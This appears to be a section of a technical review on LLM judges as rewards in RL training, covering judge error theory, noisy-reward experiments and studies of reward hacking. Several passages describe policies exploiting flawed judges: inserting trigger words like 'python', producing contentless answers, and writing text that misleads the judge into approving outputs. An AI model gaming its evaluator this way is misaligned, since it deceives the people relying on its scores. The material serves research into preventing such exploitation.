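|---|---|---|---|
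| None (base model) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Math-Verify alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Math-Verify, then the general judge | 57.3 | – | – |
| Math-Verify, then the fine-tuned judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Math-Verify, then General Reasoner's judge | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show the later collapse. On the third dataset, the training reward diverged from the true reward after only about 200 steps, and the policy scored slightly lower than the base model.

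Fine-tuning a judge for accuracy doesn't always make it a worse reward. General Reasoner's developers also fine-tuned their judge, and it also writes out its reasoning. But it had the highest recall of any judge in the study (86%) on the answers Math-Verify rejected, and it improved on Math-Verify alone in all three training runs.

### Judges that give only a verdict

Huang and colleagues then tested how easily each judge could be fooled. They replaced the answers to 471 problems with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative text and counted how often the judges accepted the replacements as correct. Many judges that write out their reasoning did badly, and the worst accepted one kind 78% of the time. The two versions of xVerify, which give a verdict directly, accepted each of six representative kinds about 1% of the time or less.

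Larger judges usually accepted fewer false answers, but size alone did not ensure this. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 1.2% of them on average, while a math-specialized version of the same size accepted 12.0%. Fine-tuning had also made the small judge more vulnerable to one kind of text, raising its acceptance rate from 21.7% to 35.0%.

The team found no reward hacking when they trained a policy with xVerify-3B reviewing Math-Verify's rejections. The training reward stayed within 0.004 of the estimated true reward. The policy scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 20.4% for the policy trained with the general judge.

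The researchers call xVerify discriminative, but unlike the discriminative reward models described earlier, it is a language model that outputs its verdict as text. It does not write a critique first. The researchers suggest that writing a critique makes a judge easier for the policy to manipulate, because misleading text in an answer can influence the judge's reasoning and then its verdict.

The experiment doesn't establish that the critique was the cause. xVerify-3B has twice as many parameters as the fine-tuned judge, and it was trained on more examples and a wider range of questions. The result also applies only to reference-based judges, which need a critique less than other judges do.

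### Why test scores and training results differ

A test set is fixed, while the policy's output changes throughout training. The 8,000 solutions in the test by Huang and colleagues came from capable models, which rarely give answers with no content. Once something else earned a reward, nothing in training kept the policy writing solutions like those. Judges can also lose accuracy as the policy improves, even if the policy never exploits them.

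Training also produces far more solutions than any test contains. Each step in the study used 1,024 problems with eight rollouts per problem, so the policy had written about 3.7 million rollouts by step 450. If one rollout in 100,000 has a feature that makes the judge accept a wrong answer, a test of 8,000 rollouts has a 92% chance of containing no example. The policy would have produced about 37 by step 450, and rewarding them can make them more common.

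An average can't reveal this kind of error. The combined checker had a precision of about 98% with both the general judge and the fine-tuned one, yet the policy exploited only the fine-tuned judge. Even at that precision, a policy can exploit a judge if it can learn to trigger one of the remaining false positives.

A judge's accuracy also depends on what share of the solutions are correct. By Li and colleagues' figures, xVerify-8B accepts about 6% of wrong solutions and Qwen2.5-7B about 25%. If these error rates stayed the same, the two judges' accuracy would change with the policy's success rate as follows.

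| Share of solutions that are correct | xVerify-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 77% |
| 45% (as in the benchmark) | 90% | 84% |
| 90% | 86% | 92% |

The stricter judge is more accurate until the policy is right about 69% of the time, after which the more lenient one is. A developer could choose either judge depending on the test set.

If only ten of 100 training rollouts are correct, both judges would reward about nine of those ten, but xVerify-8B would also reward about six wrong rollouts and Qwen2.5-7B about 22. This favors xVerify-8B as long as it accepts most correct answers. In mathematics, however, it rejects 44% of them, which could remove much of the training signal from problems that the policy rarely solves.

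### What a more predictive test would measure

Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers report false-positive and false-negative rates separately and measure them on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training. A breakdown by difficulty would also help, since false positives do the most harm on the hardest problems. A single accuracy figure, measured on a balanced set of other models' solutions, provides none of this information.

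A test should also include outputs that a policy might produce once it no longer attempts the problem. VerifierBench, the test set that Liu and colleagues built for CompassVerifier, partly does this, since about 7% of its items are invalid responses. Most of these are ordinary failures, though, and a policy can produce stranger ones during training. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark doesn't identify reward hacking.

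Deliberate attempts to fool the judge are better at predicting which judges a policy will exploit, but they aren't fully reliable. The general 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted more than 20% of the false answers in four of the six representative categories, yet it trained a good policy. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find those flaws. If so, a judge that is safe with one policy could fail with a stronger one, and developers would need to repeat the test for each policy they train.

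A short trial run would not have revealed the problem with the fine-tuned judge either, because its reward looked normal for about 450 steps. Developers can regrade a sample of rollouts at every checkpoint, as the team did with GPT-4o, and stop training when the two rewards start to diverge. This detects the problem only after it has started, and it works only if the second grader doesn't make the same mistakes.

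## Do judge errors act like random noise?

If a judge made mistakes at random, a developer could tolerate many of them. The wrong verdicts would partly cancel out over thousands of rollouts, and the policy would still learn, only more slowly. Some researchers therefore argue that an imperfect judge is good enough, citing a mathematical result about random errors and experiments that corrupt correct rewards at random. Their critics mostly doubt that real judges' errors are random.

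### How random errors slow learning

The mathematical result comes from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?* They assume that a judge's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the solution is right. The false-positive rate (FPR) and the false-negative rate (FNR) then describe the judge completely, and Youden's index combines them:

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A judge that never errs has a J of 1. If J is 0, the judge accepts wrong solutions as often as correct ones, so its verdicts carry no information. If J is negative, it accepts wrong solutions more often than correct ones.

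Take a single problem, and let p be the share of the policy's rollouts that are wrong. A correct rollout earns 1 − FNR on average and a wrong one earns FPR, so the difference between them is J. Across all rollouts, the mean reward q and the standard deviation σ are

q = (1 − p)(1 − FNR) + p · FPR

σ = √(q(1 − q))

GRPO subtracts the same mean from every reward, which leaves the difference at J, and then divides by the standard deviation. In a large group, the expected advantage gap between correct and wrong rollouts is therefore

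gap = J / σ

Suppose that 60% of the rollouts are wrong and that the judge has a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1. Then J is 0.7, q is 0.48, σ is about 0.50 and the gap is about 1.40. With an error-free judge, q would be 0.40, σ about 0.49 and the gap about 2.04. The policy therefore learns at about 69% of the speed it would with an error-free judge.

The gap determines how fast the share of wrong solutions changes:

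dp/dt = −η · (J / σ) · p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. One factor of p(1 − p) appears because the policy learns by comparing correct and wrong rollouts, and it needs both. The other appears because the same change in the model's internal scores moves a probability less when it is close to 0 or 1. Every term except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- If J is above 0, the share of wrong solutions shrinks toward zero.
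- If J is 0, the policy drifts without improving.
- If J is below 0, wrong solutions take over.

As long as J is positive, errors change how quickly the policy learns but not where it ends up, which is the "rate, not fate" argument. Rad and colleagues estimate that a policy needs about twice as much training with a judge whose J is 0.5 as with a perfect judge. The MATH-500 judge mentioned earlier, with error rates of 33.6% and 16.2%, has a J of almost exactly 0.5.

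The slowdown also depends on how hard the problem is. The formula gives these values for the judge in the example.

| Share of rollouts that are wrong | Gap without errors | Gap with errors | Learning speed with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 36% |
| 60% | 2.04 | 1.40 | 69% |
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 45% |
| 1% | 10.05 | 2.26 | 23% |

Judge errors do the most harm on problems that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. With a perfect judge, the share of wrong solutions eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If the judge has any false negatives, the share falls only in proportion to 1/t. Halving this share then takes twice the total training time, rather than about 1.4 times.

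Judges with the same J can also slow learning by different amounts. Suppose J is 0.7 and the policy fails a problem 95% of the time. If all the judge's errors are false negatives, the policy learns at 83% of the speed it would reach with an error-free judge, but if they are all false positives, it learns at 32% of that speed. The two figures swap on a problem that the policy solves 95% of the time. So on hard problems, even random false positives slow learning more than false negatives do.

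Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model on Python programming tasks with artificial judging errors. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as predicted. However, the runs lasted only two passes through the data, and by the end the policies trained with errors had not caught up with those trained without errors. Gupta and Joshi report that at a J of 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

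### Experiments with flipped rewards

Flipping a reward turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. If a share f of rewards flips, both error rates equal f and J is 1 − 2f, so learning should continue as long as fewer than half the rewards are wrong.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) came close to that limit in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, where they trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and flipped the rewards for whole questions at a time. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's MATH-500 accuracy rose from 4.82% to 72.02% with 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.85% without flips. At 50%, where J is zero, it did not learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% of questions flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

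In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested smaller error rates and tested the two kinds of error separately. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO, added errors to the verdicts of a rule checker, and ran each setting with three random seeds. The table shows averages across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Errors added | J of the added errors | Accuracy per attempt (%) | Problems solved at least once in 32 attempts (%) |
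|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 48.4 | 70.1 |
| 5% false negatives | 0.95 | 48.2 | 69.8 |
| 10% false negatives | 0.90 | 47.8 | 69.3 |
| 5% false positives | 0.95 | 47.6 | 68.9 |
| 10% false positives | 0.90 | 46.8 | 67.7 |

All the accuracy losses are small, and the loss from 5% false negatives is smaller than the ordinary variation between seeds. But false positives reduce accuracy two to four times as much as false negatives at the same rate. Fu and colleagues also tested their own training method, which adds a bonus for variety among the solutions the checker accepts. Its accuracy fell by similar amounts, 0.7 points with 10% false negatives and 1.8 with 10% false positives.

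### Flipping whole groups and single rollouts

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied how the arrangement of errors affects training. They trained models on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. Because the test results were reliable, they could deliberately add errors to the rewards and still score the models reliably on 90 other problems.

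The main experiment flipped every reward in a group together and drew new flips each time the policy returned to a problem. Without flips, Qwen3 8B averaged 0.890 late in training. It stayed within one point of that score with up to 20% of groups flipped, and lost about two points at 30%. At 40% and above, its score dropped substantially. These estimates are rough. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

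The researchers then kept the flip rate at 10% and changed which results flipped together. The table shows each policy's final score.

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no flips) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests on all rollouts in the group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test on all rollouts in the group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests on one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test on one rollout | 0.852 | 0.864 |

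Flips that affected a whole group lowered performance by at most 1.5 points, while flips that affected single rollouts lowered it by 2.0 to 4.9 points. Most settings had only one or two runs, so the exact differences are uncertain.

The arithmetic of GRPO helps to explain the pattern. When a flip turns a group's rewards from (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0, 1, 1, 1), every advantage keeps its size and changes its sign. If a share f of groups flips, the average advantage is

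(1 − f) · A + f · (−A) = (1 − 2f) · A

where A is the clean advantage. With 10% of groups flipped, the policy therefore keeps 80% of the clean signal on every problem, whatever its difficulty. Single flips at the same rate also change the standard deviation. By Rad and colleagues' formula, they leave only about 50% of the signal on a problem that the policy fails 95% of the time.

Flipping every reward in a group also has no effect when the rollouts are all correct or all wrong. If all eight are wrong, for example, the flip gives them equal rewards, so there is still no update. If each reward instead has an independent 10% chance of being flipped, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight wrong rollouts earns a reward, and the policy then moves toward a wrong solution.

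Plesner and colleagues ran a small check outside programming, on graduate-level science questions, with one run each at flip rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. The policy scored 0.540 before training. Its best score was 0.600 without flips and at most 0.605 with them.

### Replacing random flips with a real judge

The same team also replaced the unit tests with a language model judge that read the policy's code and predicted whether it would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B reached a best score of 0.871 and finished at 0.869, not far below the 0.884 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and finished at 0.652.

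The smaller judge accepted more than 90% of correct results, as the larger one did, but more of the results it accepted were wrong. The reward it gave also kept rising while the policy's true score fell. Random errors with a constant, positive J should not produce this pattern, which looks more like reward hacking. These results don't prove reward hacking, because the two curves came from different sets of problems and each judge had only one run. Llama 3.1 8B's score also fell from 0.658 to 0.505 when it was trained with real tests, so a late decline can have other causes.

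Some real errors seem to behave like noise. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which incomplete unit tests accepted wrong programs. These false positives inflated the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and they did not become more common over 800 steps. However, the policy never learned to exploit these test errors, whereas it might learn to exploit a language-model judge's errors.

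### Errors that repeat on the same question

When a reward is flipped at random, the question usually gets the right reward the next time the policy attempts it, but a question with a wrong reference answer gets the wrong reward every time. J should therefore be calculated separately for each question.

Suppose the stored reference answer to a question is wrong, and the policy gives that wrong answer 30% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time. The checker rejects every correct solution and accepts half of the wrong ones, so J is 1 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If half the questions in a dataset are like this and the checker makes no errors on the rest, the average J is 0.25. From that average we would expect slow learning, but the policy is learning the wrong answer on half the questions.

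Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested errors of this kind. They started with a dataset that Shao and colleagues had used to show that training on entirely wrong reference answers works almost as well as training on correct ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated the supposedly wrong answers, and 8 of the 20 that Zhu and Kang inspected were correct.

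They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong answers with this list using Math-Verify, and had GPT-5 recheck those that did not match. They removed 16.4% of the data because the supposedly wrong answer was correct or equivalent to a correct one, which left 12,769 problems. A manual check of 100 of these found no errors by the judge.

When trained only on wrong answers from the cleaned dataset, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct answers, 10.0 lower on AIME problems and 8.5 lower on problems from the AMC, an easier competition. Rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box worked at least as well as training it on wrong answers. The model earned 149% more reward from the wrong answers than from the correct ones, because the wrong answers were mistakes it already tended to make.

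The loss was smaller when fewer reference answers were wrong. With 10% wrong, it averaged 1.5 points, close to the 1.6 points that Fu and colleagues measured with 10% random false positives, though the models differed. Repeated errors can also do less harm than random ones. Policies still learned when half the reference answers were wrong, because the other half gave consistently correct rewards. Lv and colleagues' policy learned nothing when rewards were flipped at random for half the questions, which makes J zero on every question.

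Zhu and Kang tested the effect of human errors using 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They found and corrected mistakes in 372 of the examples. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones.

These were mistakes in the reference answers, and Zhu and Kang consider faults in checkers easier to fix. But a reference-based judge repeats any mistake in its reference. A reference-free judge with the same systematic errors as the policy could have a similar effect, because it would accept the wrong answers the policy gives most often.

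### Errors correlated within a group

Mistakes can also cluster within a group of rollouts. For example, if a rule checker can't parse a reference answer, it rejects every correct solution to that problem. In a later paper that Gupta and Joshi cite, Xin measured this clustering in groups of eight and found an intraclass correlation of 0.53. The correlation is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the checker errs on all or none of the relevant rollouts in a group. Part of the clustering may arise because some problems are harder than others.

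Clustering has mixed effects on learning. Plesner and colleagues worked out what happens if a judge makes one decision about whether to reject all the correct rollouts in a group and a separate one about whether to accept all the wrong ones. With the error rates from the earlier example, 0.1 and 0.2, the group's advantages would be:

- correct with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72;
- reversed with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02;
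- zero with probability 0.26, because every rollout earns the same reward.

The average is 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70 of the clean advantage, which equals J. Clustered errors therefore mostly erase the training signal rather than misdirect it. The policy can still learn from the problem on a later pass if the judge makes new decisions each time, but it never will if a parsing fault causes the rejections.

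Correlated errors also limit what a developer can gain by adding judges. If nine judges each made independent mistakes 20% of the time, a majority vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

### Limited training budgets

The claim that errors change only the speed of learning assumes that training can continue for as long as needed. Developers usually stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning leaves them with a worse model.

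Many training setups also use a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Gupta and Joshi point out that in Rad and colleagues' own analysis, training with this penalty settles at a mixture of correct and wrong solutions that depends on J, where the pull of the reward balances the penalty. A noisier judge weakens that pull, so the policy ends with more wrong solutions, and extra training does not remove the difference.

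El Mansouri and colleagues trained with both a fixed budget and this penalty. According to Gupta and Joshi, independent flips lowered their policies' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. The team had also turned off clipping, which normally limits each update in GRPO. Restoring it in a short test raised the score for training with errors by about 6 points, so the setup may explain part of the drop.

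Errors can also damage abilities outside the training task, and a developer who tracks only scores on that task would miss the damage. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, training on mathematics with uncorrected errors lowered a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on ARC-Challenge, a science test, from 73.9 to 43.9.

### Why experiments need a random-reward control

A policy can improve even when its rewards contain no information. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of zero, so under Rad and colleagues' theory they should have produced no systematic improvement.

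The gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such results to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so in only 3.8%. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

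*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that contamination is not the whole explanation. Random rewards helped Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics but not Llama-3.1-8B, yet both models improved on other tasks that already suited their abilities. Neither gained much on difficult logic problems. Shao and colleagues proposed instead that clipping strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. Later researchers calculated that this effect is too small to account for the gains, and their cause remains unsettled.

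Training with random reference answers made Zhu and Kang's model worse than it was before training. This is consistent with their other results, because random reference answers don't produce random rewards. If the stored answer is an arbitrary whole number between 1 and 1,000, a correct solution almost never earns a reward, and nearly every solution that does earn one is wrong, so J is slightly negative instead of zero.

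If training with a judge raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 20 points, the judge's verdicts may therefore have contributed nothing. Developers can check by training a second copy of the policy with random rewards and counting only the improvement beyond what that copy gains. Gupta and Joshi also recommend adding a control that rewards only format, and using more than one model family and benchmarks newer than the policy. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model.

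Lv and colleagues' experiment effectively included a random-reward control, since flipping 50% of the rewards makes them random. Qwen2.5-7B learned nothing in that run, so its improvement with 40% flips probably came from the remaining signal. Llama's collapse at 30% still suggests that tolerance for errors depends heavily on the policy. Improvement unrelated to the rewards is also less of a problem when comparing two judges that train the same policy, because it should appear in both runs.

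### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a judge errs, they can try to compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed two methods for doing this in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*.

Backward correction replaces each reward r with a value that is right on average:

corrected r = (r − FPR) / J

With a false-positive rate of 0.2 and a false-negative rate of 0.1, J is 0.7, so an accepted solution gets a reward of 0.8 / 0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.2 / 0.7 = −0.29. A correct solution then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, the same as with a perfect judge. The method requires knowing both error rates. It also becomes unstable when J is small. For example, dividing by a J of 0.1 multiplies the random variation in the rewards by ten.

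Forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It weights each rollout's contribution to the update by FNR if the judge accepts the solution and by FNR − 1 if the judge rejects it. The average update then points in the direction it would with an error-free judge, although its size may differ. In the example, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. The average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for correct solutions and 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7, which is −J, for wrong ones. The policy therefore moves away from wrong solutions, and the false-positive rate affects only how fast.

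Both corrections have to come after GRPO's normalization. Normalization would otherwise cancel backward correction, which subtracts one constant from every reward and divides the result by another.

Developers can estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of a rule checker's rejections to a small judge. In an experiment with artificial false negatives that depended on the answer's format, forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, it scored only 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than the uncorrected rule reward. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated error rates from labeled examples and applied a related correction to learned reward models, which raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points.

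Both methods assume the same error rates for every question. Zhu and Kang gave forward correction the true average rates for a dataset in which half the reference answers were wrong, and it still did no better than ordinary GRPO. When a question's reference answer is wrong, J can be negative, but a correction based on the average treats it as positive. On the database questions, policies trained with forward correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data, and one model did significantly worse with the correction than without it.

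Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

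## When the policy learns to exploit the judge

A judge's error rates will change during training if its errors depend on something in the solution, such as a word or a layout, because the policy can learn to use that feature more often. The claim that judge errors only slow learning assumes that these rates stay constant. After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi concluded that an error's harm depends more on whether the policy can find and reproduce it than on how often it occurs.

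In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence by experimenting with deliberately flawed checkers. They call an error systematic if it depends on the problem or the solution's content, not only on whether the solution is correct. Policies can learn to avoid such errors as well as to trigger them.

### Planting flaws in a perfect checker

The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such answers exactly, so the researchers always knew the true reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, using 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. Both models started with a true reward of about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 when trained with an error-free checker.

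The researchers then added one flaw at a time to the checker and saw four kinds of outcome:

- **Ideal:** the true reward rises as it would with a perfect checker.
- **Delayed:** it rises more slowly but reaches a similar level.
- **Plateau:** it rises, then stalls at a lower level.
- **Collapse:** it falls, sometimes almost to zero.

The table shows how often each trained policy solved a new problem in a single attempt (pass@1, in %).

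| Flaw in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Ideal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delayed |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delayed |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delayed |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
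| Accepts any solution containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Accepts any solution containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by 3.4 points, while accepting wrong answers only if they contained "python" lowered it by 85. The plateaus may also reflect less learning than they seem to. Untrained Qwen scored 20.6% with ordinary sampling but 53.3% with less random sampling, so some of the rise to 64.3% could come from more consistent answers rather than better arithmetic.

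Systematic false negatives did much less damage because the policies learned to avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so its false-negative rate began near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to add repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at the arithmetic.

### Why one word did more harm than another

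The effect on the policies' solutions depended on the rewarded word. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" opened with that word and then reasoned mostly correctly. Policies rewarded for "python" wrote a program to compute the sum, had no way to run it, and made up its output. In one example, the policy answered −33.054 to the sum above, but the correct answer is 79.637.

Egashira and colleagues use a measure called conditional advantage to capture this difference. A trigger is the feature that makes the checker accept a wrong answer. If Sₜ is the set of rollouts that contain trigger t, and A*(y) is the advantage that rollout y would get from an error-free checker, then

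C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the rollouts in Sₜ

Suppose two of four rollouts are correct, so the true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A trigger that appears in both correct rollouts and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +0.33, while a trigger that appears only in the two wrong rollouts has one of −1. A positive value means solutions with the trigger tend to be better than average.

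To test the measure, the researchers picked three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of untrained OLMo's solutions. They trained about 60 policies, each with a checker that accepted any solution containing one particular phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
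| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Use the phrase in correct working |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Use the phrase in correct working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solve the problem without the phrase |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeat the instructions instead of answering |

A phrase with a positive conditional advantage spreads along with correct solutions. Once almost every rollout contains it, almost every rollout earns a reward, so rewards within each group become identical and training stalls. If the conditional advantage is negative, the outcome depends on how common the phrase is at the start. A common phrase earns bad solutions enough rewards to displace good ones, while a rare phrase tends to disappear as the policy learns to solve the problems.

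### How a low error rate can end in collapse

At the start of training, rewarding "reason step by" would give the checker a false-positive rate of about 13% and a Youden's index of about 0.87. The policy's true reward fell almost to zero, whereas random errors at the same rate would have slowed learning to about three-quarters of its normal speed for a policy that solved 20% of the problems.

Training itself raised the error rate. A rollout with the phrase always earned a reward, while one without it earned a reward only if the answer was right, which at first happened about one time in five. GRPO-style training therefore made the phrase more common. As more rollouts earned a reward this way, a failed attempt to solve the problem fell further below the group average, so training discouraged such attempts more strongly.

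Making a checker's flaw smaller can make the outcome worse. Training plateaued with a checker that accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the right one. When the researchers kept only the upper or lower half of that range, the checker accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the policies ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. The policies probably learned from the one-sided error to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

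The same flaw can also affect policies differently. A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" during training, so it never triggered that error and learned normally. But when the checker accepted nearly correct answers, this model collapsed at almost every tolerance the researchers tried, while the other two only plateaued. The researchers could not have predicted either result by testing the checker alone.

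Plateaus and collapses also appeared with other training algorithms, with different random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But all the experiments used one simple kind of arithmetic, and the researchers designed the judge's flaws. A real judge has many weaknesses at once, and they may vary from problem to problem.

### How often to consult a trusted checker

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasionally using the perfect checker could keep training from stalling or collapsing. When they used it for one step in ten, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. With the "python" flaw, this only slowed the collapse, and they had to use the perfect checker every second step to prevent it.

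In most cases the policy still learned the trigger, but combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then accepted nearly every rollout and gave almost no training signal, so the policy learned mainly from the steps that used the perfect checker. In the worst case, this remedy saves at most half the cost of using a trusted judge.

### Exploits of real judges in mathematics

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that many judges accept responses with no real content. In one of the researchers' training runs, the policy had collapsed into producing such responses.

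A policy can also exploit a judge by writing wrong solutions that look like ordinary work. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on grade-school word problems, using judges that saw each solution but not the reference answer. The table shows results for a 0.5-billion-parameter policy over 150 steps, measured on problems outside the training set.

| Judge | Answers the judge accepted (%) | Answers that were correct (%) |
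|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 |

The 7B judge accepted about 16% of the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers before training and 47% late in training. It also accepted a wrong answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, which correctly worked out that three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

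As a control, Wang trained the same policies with rewards based on the reference answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy made no clear gain in 150 steps, so the judge did not necessarily cause its failure to improve. But it did not get much worse with these rewards, so the judge does seem to have caused the drop to 9%. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points with reference-based rewards but showed no clear gain with any judge.

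Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, saw a similar pattern when Qwen3 models trained on the same kind of problem using their own verdicts. The share of solutions that passed rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at 20%. Zhou had limited the models' usual reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a policy that solves most of its problems has less room for this kind of exploitation.

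### Exploits on open-ended tasks

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks without a single correct answer. They compared judges that reason in writing before scoring with judges that give only a score. They trained both kinds to match the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which also graded the final policies trained with these judges.

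All the policies trained with the score-only judges, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, ended up reward hacking. Their training rewards approached the maximum while their scores from the larger model fell. A bigger judge generally delayed this but did not prevent it.

Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters kept earning higher scores from the larger model. But one high-scoring policy was not doing what users asked. It had learned to write text that misled the judge into approving its outputs, and the researchers found such text in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. The larger model still gave these outputs high scores after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the pattern. The outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, which preferred them to a baseline model's creative writing about 90% of the time.

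A judge's agreement with the larger model did not predict how highly the larger model would rate policies trained with that judge. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.94 out of 100 for agreement and an 8-billion-parameter one scored 85.99, but the larger model gave high ratings only to policies trained with the smaller judge. Only the smaller judge had been trained on examples of the larger model's reasoning, so it may have acquired the same weaknesses. Regrading rollouts with a stronger judge therefore offers little protection if the weaker judge was trained on the stronger one's reasoning.

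The score-only judges did worse here than xVerify, which also gives a verdict without a critique but resisted exploitation in mathematics. Much of the difference is probably because xVerify compared the policy's answer with a reference answer, while these judges had to assess the quality of a whole reply without one.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied judges that mark medical and science answers against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the training judge had just started to credit. They define the exploitation rate as the weighted share of these new credits that all three models reject.

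| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b (stronger) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Part of the rise under the weaker judge could have a harmless cause. As a policy runs out of criteria it can learn to meet, a larger share of the new credits will be mistakes, even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. However, the medical policy also got worse on a separate health benchmark, where its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Each setting had only one training run.

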